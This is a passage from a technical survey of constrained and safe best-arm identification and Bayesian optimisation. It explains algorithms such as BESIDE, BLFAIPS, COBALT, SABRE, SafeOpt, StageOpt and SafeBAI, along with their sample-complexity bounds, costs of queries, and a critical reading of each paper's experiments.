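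Camilleri and colleagues also prove a lower bound for each individual problem, which BESIDE doesn't generally match. An arm that is infeasible and also earns less than x* could be the right answer only if the data were misleading about both its cost and its reward, so evidence about either counts against it. The lower bound assumes that the learner already knows the best arm and the easier way to rule out each of the others, and only has to confirm them. Camilleri and colleagues think this assumption makes the bound too low, and conjecture that a better one would nearly match BESIDE.

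### Experiments with BESIDE

The theoretical version of BESIDE is impractical. Its first phase must reduce uncertainty to about a hundredth of the relevant gaps, which alone multiplies the number of queries by 10,000. The experiments use a simpler version that removes arms explicitly.

Camilleri and colleagues compared BESIDE with a baseline that first estimates every safety gap and then looks for the best arm among those it found feasible. In one test, all arms were feasible, but the best was hard to certify and the second best was easy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, BESIDE needed fewer queries than the baseline, and about half as many with 100 arms. The test was built to favour a learner that can use the second-best arm early, and the tolerance ε is very loose on the scale from −1 to 1 that the theory assumes. BESIDE also beat the baseline on random problems with 50 available queries. On the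 problem with P and Q, it beat a method that used only the design for differences.

The most practical test concerns classifiers. The goal is the most accurate classifier whose false discovery rate, the share of its positive predictions that are wrong, is at most q. Each classifier is an arm, described by a vector z with a 1 for each example that it labels positive and a 0 for each of the others. A query asks for the true label of one example. If η is the vector of probabilities that each example is truly positive, the limit on the false discovery rate becomes

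(1 − η − q)ᵀz ≤ 0,

where 1 and q stand for vectors with the same number in every place. The constraint is therefore linear in z, with one unknown weight for each example.

There are too many possible classifiers to compute BESIDE's designs exactly, so Camilleri and colleagues compute both designs for a small set of classifiers. They build this set by adding random noise to the labels collected so far, training several classifiers on the results and adjusting each to meet the limit. The design for safety favours examples that the classifiers label positive, because only those affect the false discovery rate. The design for differences favours examples on which the classifiers disagree. Each design supplies half of the new queries.

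On the Adult data, which labels 48,842 people by whether their income is above or below $50,000, this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate. On the German Credit data, it needed about half as many to reach a given precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. These are averages over 5 trials for Adult and 25 for German Credit. A reduction this large matters when people supply the labels. However, the comparison with random sampling doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from combining the two designs. BESIDE's guarantee also doesn't cover the heuristic.

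### A fixed number of queries

BESIDE works under fixed confidence. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) instead fixes a budget of N queries and studies how fast the probability of error can fall as N grows.

Let the noise in rewards and costs be normal with variances σ² and γ². Consider every pair of weights (θ′, φ′) under which x* would not be the best feasible arm. The best achievable rate is

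Γ = max over λ of the min over (θ′, φ′) of ½·[(θ′ − θ)ᵀA_λ(θ′ − θ)/σ² + (φ′ − φ)ᵀA_λ(φ′ − φ)/γ²].

Γ is the average evidence per query against the closest wrong explanation, under the best design. In the three-arm example with σ = γ = 1, the best design gives about 39% of the queries to arm 1, 39% to arm 2 and 22% to arm 3, and Γ is about 0.0176. If the error probability were exactly exp(−ΓN), it would fall to 5% after about 170 queries.

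Since the learner doesn't know θ and φ, it can't calculate this design. Bian and Tan's algorithm, BLFAIPS, approaches it by setting two procedures against each other. One looks for plausible wrong explanations, and the other looks for queries that would expose them. For query number t, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Find the arm that would be the best feasible one if the current estimates were correct.
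2. Draw random weights from a normal distribution around the estimates, accepting only weights under which that arm would not be the answer.
3. Choose a query according to the current proportions, or, with probability 1/t^¼, according to a general design that reduces uncertainty about all arms.
4. Raise the proportions of the queries whose expected answers differ most between the drawn weights and the estimates.

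After N queries, BLFAIPS draws one more pair of weights, this time without the restriction in step 2, and returns the best feasible arm under them.

Bian and Tan prove that the error of BLFAIPS falls at rate Γ as N goes to infinity and that no method of choosing queries is faster. They describe this as the first matching pair of bounds for constrained problems with a fixed budget. However, the rate leaves out factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. An error bound of exp(√N − ΓN) has the same rate as exp(−ΓN), but in the example it exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, until N reaches about 3,200. The general design in step 3 also becomes rare only slowly and still receives about a fifth of the first 2,000 queries.

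The theorem also uses an unusual measure of error, which is the probability that weights drawn from the posterior after a run lead to the wrong arm. The posterior describes which weights are plausible given the answers. A user may instead want to know how often the algorithm would return a wrong arm if the experiment were repeated, and that frequency depends on rare runs with misleading answers. One step of the proof holds only with probability at least 1 − 28/N, and 28/N shrinks much more slowly than exp(−ΓN), so the proof doesn't establish that the frequency falls exponentially. Γ also doesn't distinguish between returning an infeasible arm and returning one that is feasible but not the best.

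Bian and Tan tested BLFAIPS on a problem with two features and five arms, in 50 runs of 2,000 queries each. In the hardest version, the two best feasible arms had rewards of 1 and about 0.995. BLFAIPS found the right arm more often than constrained versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses arms using random draws from the posterior. It also did better at finding, among 20 films, the highest-rated one with an IMDb rating below 7.5, in 50 runs of 5,000 queries each. These results support using BLFAIPS at moderate budgets, but 50 runs are too few to confirm an exponential rate.

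### Nonlinear rewards and costs

All these methods assume that rewards and costs are linear in known features. Constrained Bayesian optimisation instead models them with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. After each measurement, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every input, including untried ones. The learner can use these to form intervals and rule out inputs, much as it rules out arms.

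An older approach scores each input by its expected improvement in reward multiplied by its probability of being feasible. It learns about the constraint only as a by-product of looking for high rewards. Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints*, instead make learning the boundary of the feasible region a goal of its own. Their algorithm, COBALT, keeps an input x in its region of interest only if both of these conditions hold:

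- the lower end of its cost interval is at most the threshold, so x may be feasible;
- the upper end of its reward interval is at least L, the highest lower end among inputs already shown to be feasible.

If the intervals are correct, an input that fails the first condition is infeasible, and one that fails the second is worse than a known feasible input. Within the region, COBALT finds the input with the widest cost interval among those it has not yet classified, and the input whose reward could exceed L by the most. It compares the width of that interval with the possible gain over L and queries the input with the larger value. The choice therefore depends on the units. If a designer expresses cost in percentage points instead of fractions, the cost intervals become a hundred times wider and COBALT spends more queries on the boundary, unless the designer rescales both functions first.

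Zhang and colleagues prove that after enough queries, the interval for the best achievable reward is narrow with high probability. They assume that the reward and the costs are independent draws from known Gaussian processes, and that the best feasible input lies at least a fixed distance from the boundary. The second assumption excludes many ordinary problems. For example, if a higher dose always works better but causes more side effects, the best dose is exactly at the limit. On a finite grid of doses, the best one is usually slightly below the limit, but a finer grid brings it closer.

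They compared COBALT with three other methods on six tasks, in which between 0.38% and 78% of the inputs were feasible. On a one-dimensional test function with 1,000 possible inputs and noisy measurements, only COBALT consistently found the best feasible input within 2,000 queries, enough to try every input twice. COBALT was slower than the others at first on this function and on a car design task with seven inputs and eight constraints, probably because it was using queries on the boundary. It overtook them later, after they had converged on local optima. The older methods may be the better choice for a user who can make only a few queries.

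### When the answer may be a mixture

If the limit applies only to the average cost, the best answer may be a mixture of arms, and the two proofs that rule out single arms no longer work. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, A has reward 0 and cost 0, B has reward 1 and cost 0.5, and C has reward 4 and cost 1. Playing A and C half the time each earns an average reward of 2 at an average cost of 0.5, which beats B. The best answer therefore includes both C, which is infeasible by itself, and A, which earns less than B. To rule out B, the learner has to show that a mixture of A and C earns more at the same average cost.

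The learner also has to find the proportions, which depend on the exact costs. Suppose it knows everything except the cost of C, which it has narrowed down to between 0.9 and 1.1. It can safely play C only 0.5/1.1 ≈ 45% of the time, which earns 1.82 instead of 2 if the true cost is 1. Halving the interval's width roughly halves this loss but takes four times as many queries. No finite number of noisy answers gives the exact proportions, so a learner that may return a mixture needs a tolerance even when every arm's cost is far from the threshold.

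## What a query costs

The bounds so far count queries and treat them all as equally expensive. Learning involves three separate losses: the expense of obtaining an answer, the harm from trying an unsafe arm, and the reward forgone in the meantime. For example, a clinic that compares doses pays for each laboratory test, may injure a patient whose dose is too strong, and treats its patients less well while it experiments than it would if it knew the best dose.

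A method can reduce one of these and increase another. A panel of paid tasters is expensive but loses the manufacturer no sales. Trying recipes on paying customers is almost free to organise, but every mediocre cookie loses the manufacturer some goodwill. A driving simulator harms nobody and loses no reward, so only the computing time matters.

The learner usually knows in advance how much money or time a query will take, but it can't know how much harm the query will do, because that depends on the constraint it is trying to learn. For this reason, some methods forbid risky trials outright instead of assigning a number to the harm. Below, "price" means the money or time an answer takes, since "cost" already means the constraint value.

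### Fewer queries at a higher price

Suppose a chemist wants to discard a drug that is both too toxic and less potent than a rival whose potency and safety are already established. The drug exceeds the toxicity limit by 0.5 and falls short of the rival's potency by 0.2. With normal noise of variance 1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 17 toxicity tests or 106 potency tests. If a toxicity test costs $500 and a potency test $20, the 17 toxicity tests cost $8,500, about four times the $2,120 for the 106 potency tests.

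The chemist has this choice only because the tests can be ordered separately. Cai and Kandasamy likewise allow separate queries for an arm's reward and each of its m constraints. With BESIDE, every query returns the reward and all the constraints together.

### What each arm requires

When the learner can choose the test, the work an arm requires depends on what the learner has to prove about it:

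| Arm | What the learner must show | Complexity term |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible, higher reward than x* | It breaks some constraint | 1/(largest excess over a threshold)² |
| Feasible, lower reward than x* | Its reward is lower | 1/(reward gap to x*)² |
| Infeasible, lower reward than x* | Either of these | The smaller of the two terms |
| x* itself | It meets all m constraints and beats the next best feasible arm | Sum of 1/(safety gap)² over all constraints, plus 1/(lead over that arm)² |

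If x* is the only feasible arm, the part for its lead disappears. Let H be the sum of the terms for all arms. For normal noise of variance 1, Cai and Kandasamy prove that any reliable method needs an expected number of tests of at least

N ≥ 2H·ln(1/(2.4δ)).

As in the earlier lower bounds, the proof looks for small changes to the problem that change the right answer. For an arm that is infeasible and also worse than x*, both its reward and its violated constraint must change. Suppose its reward is too low by D and it exceeds one threshold by v. After n₀ reward tests and n₁ tests of that constraint, the evidence against the change must satisfy

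n₀·D²/2 + n₁·v²/2 ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The two kinds of evidence add up, so using only the test with the larger gap requires the fewest tests. If the tests have prices p₀ and p₁, using only the test with the smaller ratio, p₀/D² or p₁/v², costs the least. For the toxic drug, the ratios are 500 for potency and 2,000 for toxicity. Cai and Kandasamy give every test the same price, so their algorithm would tend to test toxicity here, even though testing potency would cost less in total.

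### Testing reward and feasibility side by side

The learner doesn't know which proof is shorter, so the algorithm works on both at once. It keeps confidence intervals for every reward and constraint value, and concentrates on the arms that could still have the highest reward among those it has not discarded. Each round has these steps:

1. Choose the arm with the highest estimated reward, and the arm whose interval reaches highest among the others. Test the reward of both.
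2. For each of the two that is not yet proven feasible, test one constraint. Choose it by adding a bonus to each undecided constraint's estimate and taking the highest total. The bonus is larger for constraints with few tests.
3. Discard an arm as soon as the interval for one constraint lies wholly above the threshold. Call it feasible once the intervals for all m constraints lie below.
4. Discard every arm whose reward interval lies wholly below that of a proven feasible arm.

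When only one arm could still have the highest reward, the algorithm stops testing rewards and checks that arm's constraints. If the arm passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it and goes back to the remaining arms. If no arms are left, the algorithm reports that none is feasible.

Cai and Kandasamy call the algorithm asymptotically optimal, meaning that as δ approaches zero, its number of tests matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. The constants are large. For reward comparisons, the upper bound is 146 times the lower bound, and the upper bound counts rounds, each of which can contain four tests.

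### How the number of constraints matters

An arm that breaks one of 64 constraints is infeasible whatever its other 63 values are. The bonus rule in step 2 soon sends most tests to the constraint that looks worst, so the main term for a discarded arm doesn't grow with m. This is the basis for the claim that the number of tests does not scale linearly with the number of constraints.

The claim needs qualifying because the returned arm must pass every constraint, so its own term is a sum over all m constraints. Finding the violated constraint also takes some tests of the others, which add terms to the upper bound that grow with m but matter less as δ shrinks.

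One of the simulations has ten arms, four of them feasible, with every constraint value 0.25 from its threshold. Working out the terms gives H ≈ 98 + 16m, which rises from about 130 with two constraints to about 1,120 with 64. If every pull had to include all m + 1 tests, H would be about 98(m + 1), rising from about 295 to about 6,400. Separate tests therefore greatly reduce the growth, but the total is still linear in m once the winner's checks dominate.

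### Experiments with separate tests

Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with four others on three problems with five arms, three constraints and δ = 0.1. Two of the baselines settle one question before the other, either by finding all feasible arms first or by finding the arm with the highest reward and then checking it. TF-LUCB-C, an earlier algorithm for constrained problems, runs all four tests whenever it chooses an arm. The racing method runs all four on every arm it has not yet discarded. The table gives the number of tests relative to the new algorithm, averaged over 10 runs:

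| Problem | New algorithm | Feasibility first | Reward first | TF-LUCB-C | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All better arms infeasible | 1.0 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All arms feasible | 1.0 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Mixed | 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

The paper states that the new algorithm outperforms all the others in every experiment, but the first two rows contradict this. In the first problem, only one arm is feasible, so rewards don't need to be tested. The new algorithm still tests them alongside constraints, and needs about 70% more tests than the method that checks feasibility first. This increase is modest when the type of problem isn't known in advance, because each specialised method needs at least three times as many tests when used on the wrong type.

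The drug-discovery experiment uses results that Genovese and colleagues published in 2013 from a trial of secukinumab for rheumatoid arthritis. The arms are four doses and a placebo. At most 50% of patients may have an adverse event and at most 25% an infection. Only the 150 mg dose meets both limits, with rates of 46.5% and 20.9%, and it works for 46.5% of patients. The new algorithm needed the fewest tests, averaged over 10 simulated runs. The reward-first method did so badly that the chart omits it, probably because the 75 mg dose is almost equally effective, working for 46.9% of patients. The method tries to establish which of the two doses is more effective, although the 75 mg dose can be ruled out quickly because 61.2% of patients on it had an adverse event.

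By the formula for H, more than four fifths of the necessary tests confirm that 150 mg is within both limits, and no choice of tests can avoid them. The data also fit the model poorly, because a patient who takes a dose reveals its effect, any adverse event and any infection. A real trial would therefore observe all three together, as BESIDE assumes. The limit on adverse events excludes even the placebo, which has a rate of 58%, so the events counted include some illnesses that the drug did not cause.

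### Arms with different prices

Costs can also differ between arms. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (Kanarios, Zhang and Ying, 2024) studies how a learner can find the arm with the highest reward at the lowest total cost. The learner discovers the costs as it goes, and the problem has no safety constraint.

Take two arms with prices c₁ and c₂ and noise of variance 1. After n₁ and n₂ queries, the estimated difference in reward has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Minimising the bill c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ for a given variance makes each number of queries proportional to 1/√price, so an arm that is 100 times as expensive gets a tenth as many queries. With prices of $100 and $1 and a target variance of 0.01, the two approaches compare as follows:

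| Aim | Queries of the $100 arm | Queries of the $1 arm | Total queries | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest queries | 200 | 200 | 400 | $20,200 |
| Lowest price | 110 | 1,100 | 1,210 | $12,100 |

The cheaper plan uses three times as many queries. For two arms whose rewards differ by g, Kanarios and colleagues show that as δ approaches zero, any reliable method must spend at least about

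2(√c₁ + √c₂)²·ln(1/δ)/g².

With more arms, the best proportions have no simple formula. In an example with three arms, whose rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and whose prices are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, an algorithm that ignores prices splits its queries 46%, 46% and 8%. CTAS, which accounts for prices, splits them 23%, 72% and 5%. The best arm is the most expensive, so CTAS queries it less and makes up for the lost precision with extra queries of the second arm. If the noise is normal with variance 1, the best plan for these prices needs about 35% more queries than the plan that uses the fewest queries, but costs about 22% less.

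CTAS repeatedly uses its current estimates to calculate the best proportion of queries for each arm, then queries the arm furthest behind its proportion. Its total price matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero, but the calculation is slow. A simpler algorithm, Chernoff Overlap, discards arms found to be worse and queries the remaining arm with the smallest value of (number of queries) × √price. With normal rewards, 1,000 runs of Chernoff Overlap took 85 seconds, compared with 1,712 for CTAS. It is provably optimal only for two arms with normal noise, though it did about as well as CTAS in the experiments with three arms.

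The square root arises because, when two arms are compared, a more precise estimate of one can partly make up for a less precise estimate of the other. Comparing an arm with a known threshold involves only one estimate, so if arms share no features, the number of constraint tests an arm needs depends on its safety gap and not on what each test costs.

When arms do share features, prices affect the design. Let λ(x) be the share of the money spent on arm x, instead of its share of the queries. The matrix A_λ is then the sum of (λ(x)/price of x)·xxᵀ. In the earlier dose example, the ten-unit dose is 100 times as informative as the one-unit dose, so it is the better purchase unless its price is more than 100 times as high. This comparison leaves out harm, which may be far greater with the ten-unit dose.

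### Asking only where the answer is in doubt

A person can often judge whether an action is safe without anyone carrying it out. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot can tell from a photograph that rolling forward at the top of the stairs is unsafe. Answering takes the owner's time but doesn't damage the robot, so the learner can avoid harm altogether and limit how many questions it asks.

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) build an algorithm called SABRE on this idea. The robot now takes a sequence of T actions in each run. A policy determines which action it takes in each state, such as a position in the house. Between runs, the robot may query whether an action would be safe in a state it has visited.

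SABRE starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible rule for which actions are safe, and drops every hypothesis that contradicts a label. It certifies a policy only if all its actions are safe under every remaining hypothesis. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Among the certified policies, find one that is likely to reach states where the remaining hypotheses disagree about some action.
2. Run that policy for a batch of runs, and request labels for the disputed actions in the states it visits.
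3. Repeat these steps until the certified policies rarely reach a disputed state, then certify more policies with the new labels. Do this T times, because each enlargement lets the robot go at least one step further safely.
4. Return the certified policy with the highest reward, up to a small error.

The safety guarantee is unusually strong because it holds with certainty, rather than with probability 1 − δ. The robot never takes an unsafe action during training, and the returned policy is safe. The policy's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's with probability at least 1 − δ.

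This certainty depends on several assumptions. Every label must be correct, the true rule must be among the hypotheses, and the robot must start with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. The robot also needs a learning algorithm that can nearly maximise any reward it is given. Two technical conditions limit how many policies are needed to cover the reachable states, and how widely hypotheses close to the truth can disagree.

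Up to smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most on the order of

ln(1/ε)·ln(1/δ)·T²,

multiplied by the number of actions and by measures of the complexity of the environment and the hypotheses. The bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as T⁴/ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the runs by at least ten but adds only a roughly fixed number of labels.

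The logarithm arises for the same reason as in Rank-Search's binary search, where each correct label halves the range still in doubt. As with directional corrections, a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule, and SABRE may then certify an unsafe policy. If a person gets 1 label in 100 wrong, a set of 300 labels will contain at least one error about 95% of the time.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment with four actions and five steps per run. Over 7,000 runs, it requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions. Its final reward was close to the best possible and similar to that of an ordinary learning algorithm, which took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE earned negative rewards for most of training because it first explored a low-reward path where it could learn the safety rule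 faster.

The label bound also leaves out some human work. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the known safe policy could be to let an expert take control. Before the first labels, this may be the only certified policy, so the expert would have to handle the whole first batch. In the theorem, the size of that batch, and therefore the expert's time, grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of labels grows only logarithmically.

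### Showing people only what is new

Keeping track of all remaining hypotheses is difficult when a neural network predicts safety. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, an algorithm with a simpler criterion for when to ask. It shows a person a recorded run only if the run contains enough states unlike any in the runs already shown.

To decide whether a state is new, RLSF multiplies its features by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Similar states tend to get the same string of plus and minus signs, and RLSF treats a state as new if its string has not occurred before. Fewer states are new as training goes on, so RLSF requests feedback less often without anyone having to set a schedule.

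A state's novelty is only a rough guide to whether feedback on it would be useful. An empty stretch of road may be new but obviously safe, and SABRE would not query it if its hypotheses all gave it the same label. It would query a familiar state near the safety boundary whose safety is still uncertain.

RLSF requested feedback on 647 to 7,892 runs per task, while the competing methods received feedback on every run, on the order of 10,000. A fairer test gave other ways of choosing runs a similar budget. In one task, RLSF requested feedback on about 1,950 runs on average and performed better than choosing runs at random or by the model's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000. This comparison used only three random seeds.

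The number of runs is a poor measure of the evaluator's work. In the task with 647 runs, the evaluator gives one label to a whole run of 1,000 steps, marking it unsafe if any step is unsafe. In the task with 7,892 runs, a robot must avoid small obstacles, and the evaluator labels every step. That makes about 7.9 million labels, or roughly 2,200 hours at one second each. A script supplied all the labels in these experiments, without errors, so Chirra and colleagues did not measure how long people would take.

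Using longer segments reduces the number of labels needed but makes the learner too cautious. RLSF gives every step in a segment the segment's label, then classifies each state by majority. A safe state that occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones is therefore classified as unsafe, and the agent gives up reward to avoid it. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps in the driving tasks because untrained policies were so unsafe that almost every long segment would have been marked unsafe. RLSF does not prevent unsafe actions during training, so its reduction in feedback depends on a simulator in which crashes do no harm.

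## Keeping every query safe

Most of the methods so far may query unsafe arms while they learn. Safe exploration requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner queries no unsafe arm during the whole run. The learner must therefore certify that an arm is safe before first querying it. To do this, it needs a seed set of arms known to be safe and some regularity that makes answers about one arm informative about others.

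### Why a safe learner needs a head start

Suppose a learner knows only that exactly one of K arms is feasible. However it chooses its first query, there is at least one arm that it picks with probability 1/K or less. If that arm is the feasible one, the first query is unsafe with probability at least 1 − 1/K, which is at least 90% with ten arms.

A seed set of safe arms is not enough by itself to let the learner explore safely. Suppose the arms share no features, and two problems have the same seed arm, which is known to be safe. In the first problem, all the other arms are feasible, and in the second, none are. Until the learner queries another arm, the feedback it receives has the same distribution in both problems, so its probability of ever leaving the seed arm is also the same. This probability can be at most δ, because leaving breaks the constraint in the second problem. The learner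 therefore leaves with probability at most δ in the first problem too, however good the other arms are.

The usual regularity assumption is that the cost is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance between arms. The cost of any arm x′ is then at most c(x) + L·|x − x′|, where c(x) is the cost of arm x. The learner can certify x′ as safe from measurements of x when this sum is at most τ.

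### A safe region out of reach

Suppose a clinic adjusts the frequency x of a nerve stimulator. Discomfort rises by 0.1 per unit up to x = 7 and then falls at the same rate. The limit on discomfort is 0.6, so frequencies up to 6 and from 8 upwards are feasible. The best therapy is at x = 11, where discomfort is 0.3. The clinic knows that x = 1 is safe and that discomfort changes by at most 0.2 per unit.

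No safe learner can get from 1 to 11. In another problem that fits everything the clinic knows, discomfort keeps rising after 7, so every frequency above 6 is unsafe. The two problems produce identical answers at every frequency up to 6, so the argument about leaving the seed arm applies again, for any algorithm and any number of queries. Adding x = 9 to the seed set would let the learner explore the second region.

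The goal therefore has to depend on the seed set. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, define it with a rule for one step of expansion. With costs that must stay low, R(S) contains the set S and every x for which some x′ in S satisfies

c(x′) + ε + L·|x − x′| ≤ τ,

where ε allows for measurement error. Applying the rule to the seed set, then to the result, and so on gives the reachable set. "Optimal" now means having the highest reward in that set. In the example, this is the best frequency below 6, even if x = 11 would help the patient far more.

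*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that methods that accept a seed set of any size may never reach the true optimum. Its own method avoids this problem by requiring a more varied seed set. For linear constraints, the number of seed actions only has to grow in proportion to the number of features d.

### One expansion in numbers

Suppose the clinic measures each frequency often enough to know its discomfort to within 0.05, and that every estimate equals the true value. If the interval at frequency x has upper end u, the clinic can certify as safe every frequency from x up to x + (0.6 − u)/0.2.

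| Step | Frequency measured | Upper end of interval | Highest frequency certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.375 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 0.488 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 4.94 | 0.544 | 5.22 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 5.5, where the upper end of the interval reaches the limit. Frequencies between 5.5 and 6 are feasible, but the clinic can't certify them at this precision. Halving the measurement error moves the end point to 5.75 and takes four times as many queries at each frequency.

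The choice of L strongly affects both speed and safety. With L = 1, the clinic would need 20 steps to get as far as it now gets in three. With L = 0.05, which is below the true rate of change, the first step would certify everything up to 10 as safe, including the unsafe stretch. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that safety depends on the Lipschitz constant, which is usually unknown, and that worst-case values tend to be too large for useful expansion.

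### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and three co-authors introduced in 2015, combines this expansion with a search for high rewards. Like COBALT, it models the reward and the cost with Gaussian processes. Each round has these steps:

1. Update the intervals, and keep only the part of each that overlaps with its earlier versions. No interval can then widen, so the safe set never shrinks.
2. Enlarge the safe set, using the upper ends of the cost intervals and the Lipschitz constant.
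3. Mark the potential maximisers, which are the safe points that could still have the highest reward in the safe set.
4. Mark the potential expanders, which are the safe points where a favourable answer would certify at least one new point.
5. Query the marked point with the widest interval.

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that in one dimension, the safe set around a single seed is an interval, and the possible expanders are its end points. This is why the clinic in the example moves to the edge of the certified range each time.

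Some later versions, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes as popular, drop the Lipschitz constant. They certify a point when its own cost interval lies within the limit, so safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still uses the original rule, starting from a safe seed and expanding with a Lipschitz constant.

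### StageOpt

SafeOpt's last step compares the widths of reward and cost intervals, so its choices depend on the units, as COBALT's do. StageOpt, by Sui and colleagues, avoids this comparison by working in two stages. It first queries only expanders, always choosing the one with the widest cost interval, until every expander's cost interval is narrower than ε. It then searches the safe set for the highest reward, using any standard method. The first stage needs no reward measurements, so a clinic could begin by asking a patient only about comfort.

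With probability at least 1 − δ, all queries in the first stage are safe and the stage covers the reachable set up to the tolerance. The bound on the stage's length is proportional to the number of reachable points divided by ε², times factors that describe the complexity of the Gaussian process. The bound depends on the number of points because an expansion might add only one point.

*Transductive Active Learning* criticises SafeOpt for needlessly expanding the safe set in every direction, including those already known to have low rewards. The criticism applies even more to StageOpt, because its first stage ignores rewards. In simulations on a grid of 625 points, however, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found high rewards sooner. The simulations covered 30 random combinations of reward and cost, with ten seeds for each and only 100 queries per run.

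Sui and colleagues also used a comparison-based version of StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for spinal cord stimulation. A patient with paralysed arms and legs did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its patterns gave better results than the physicians' best choice. The results come from one patient, and the analysis assumes that the patient's response to stimulation did not improve over the ten weeks. If rehabilitation improved it, some of the late advantage may have come from recovery instead of the patterns.

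### Linear constraints

If costs are linear and the actions form a convex set, the safe actions also form a convex set, so they can't split into separate regions. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies this case, with the aim of keeping regret low relative to the best safe action. In its model, one unknown vector θ determines both the reward θᵀx and the constraint value θᵀBx, where B is a known matrix. The learner sees only noisy rewards and infers the constraint value from them.

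The seed set follows from a bound on the length of the weight vector θ. If that length is at most S₀, the constraint value of an action x is at most S₀ times the length of Bx, so x is safe whenever Bx has length at most τ/S₀. For example, if S₀ = 2, τ = 1 and B is the identity matrix, the learner can start with any action of length 0.5 or less.

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from this seed set. It then builds the confidence set of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues after every answer and permits only actions that are safe for every vector in it. For each permitted action, it finds the highest reward that any vector in the set would give, and it plays the action for which this reward is largest.

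Up to logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds grows like √T if the best safe action has a positive safety gap that the learner knows, and like T^⅔ if the gap is zero. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^⅔ is 10,000. Regret grows faster with a zero gap because the best safe action is then exactly on the safety boundary, where the learner can never certify it as safe. After n rounds of random play, the learner knows the boundary to within about 1/√n, so it loses about that much reward in each later round. The total loss is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is proportional to T^⅔.

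When the action set is convex and the reward is linear, the faster √T rate applies only if the constraint doesn't change the best action. The rate requires the best safe action to have a positive gap. If a better action existed without the constraint, the learner could move slightly towards it and earn more while staying within the limit, so the original action wouldn't be the best safe one. Later algorithms also achieve √T when the best safe action is on the boundary, by using direct measurements of the constraint.

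### Finding the best drug safely

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a trial of several drugs, each with a starting dose known to be safe. In each query, the learner picks a drug i and a dose a, and observes noisy measurements of its effect and toxicity. The learner must find the drug whose best safe dose has the greatest effect, without ever giving a toxic dose.

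In their first model, both quantities are proportional to the dose, so the effect is aθᵢ and the toxicity is aφᵢ. A drug's largest safe dose is τ/φᵢ. The algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, works in rounds and halves its measurement error e in each. Since dividing the measured toxicity by the dose a gives φᵢ to within e/a, the dose

τ / (φ̂ᵢ + e/a)

is safe, and the algorithm uses it in the next round. Take a drug with φ = 1, a limit of τ = 1 and a starting dose of 0.1. If the estimates equal the true values and e starts at 0.5, the certified dose rises to 0.17, 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92. Higher doses also give a clearer signal, so every increase makes the next estimate of φ more precise. The algorithm drops a drug as soon as its greatest possible safe effect falls below the effect that another drug is sure to achieve.

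Let Δᵢ be the difference between the greatest safe effects of the best drug and drug i. For normal noise of variance 1 and no upper limit on the doses apart from safety, Wang and colleagues prove that any reliable method needs an expected number of queries of at least

N ≥ ⅔·ln(1/(2.4δ)) · the sum over all other drugs of (1 + (θ*/φ*)² + (θᵢ/φᵢ)²)/Δᵢ²,

where θ* and φ* belong to the best drug. The 1 in the numerator represents the comparison of effects, and the other two terms come from locating the safety limits. In one of their test problems, the greatest safe effect is 1 for the best drug, 0.6 for the second and 0.2 for each of eight others. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 57 queries, and locating the limits accounts for just over half of them.

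SafeBAI-Linear matches this bound up to constants, logarithms and terms that don't depend on Δᵢ. The bound applies even to a learner that is allowed to use every safe dose from the start, so discovering the safe doses adds little when the drugs are hard to tell apart. But some of the terms that don't depend on Δᵢ can be very large. One is 1/τ⁸ per drug, which is 100 million for τ = 0.1, though this may be due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

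The lower bound excludes unsafe doses, which would be more informative, so the match also doesn't mean that experimenting safely is nearly as efficient as experimenting freely.

### When the response is not linear

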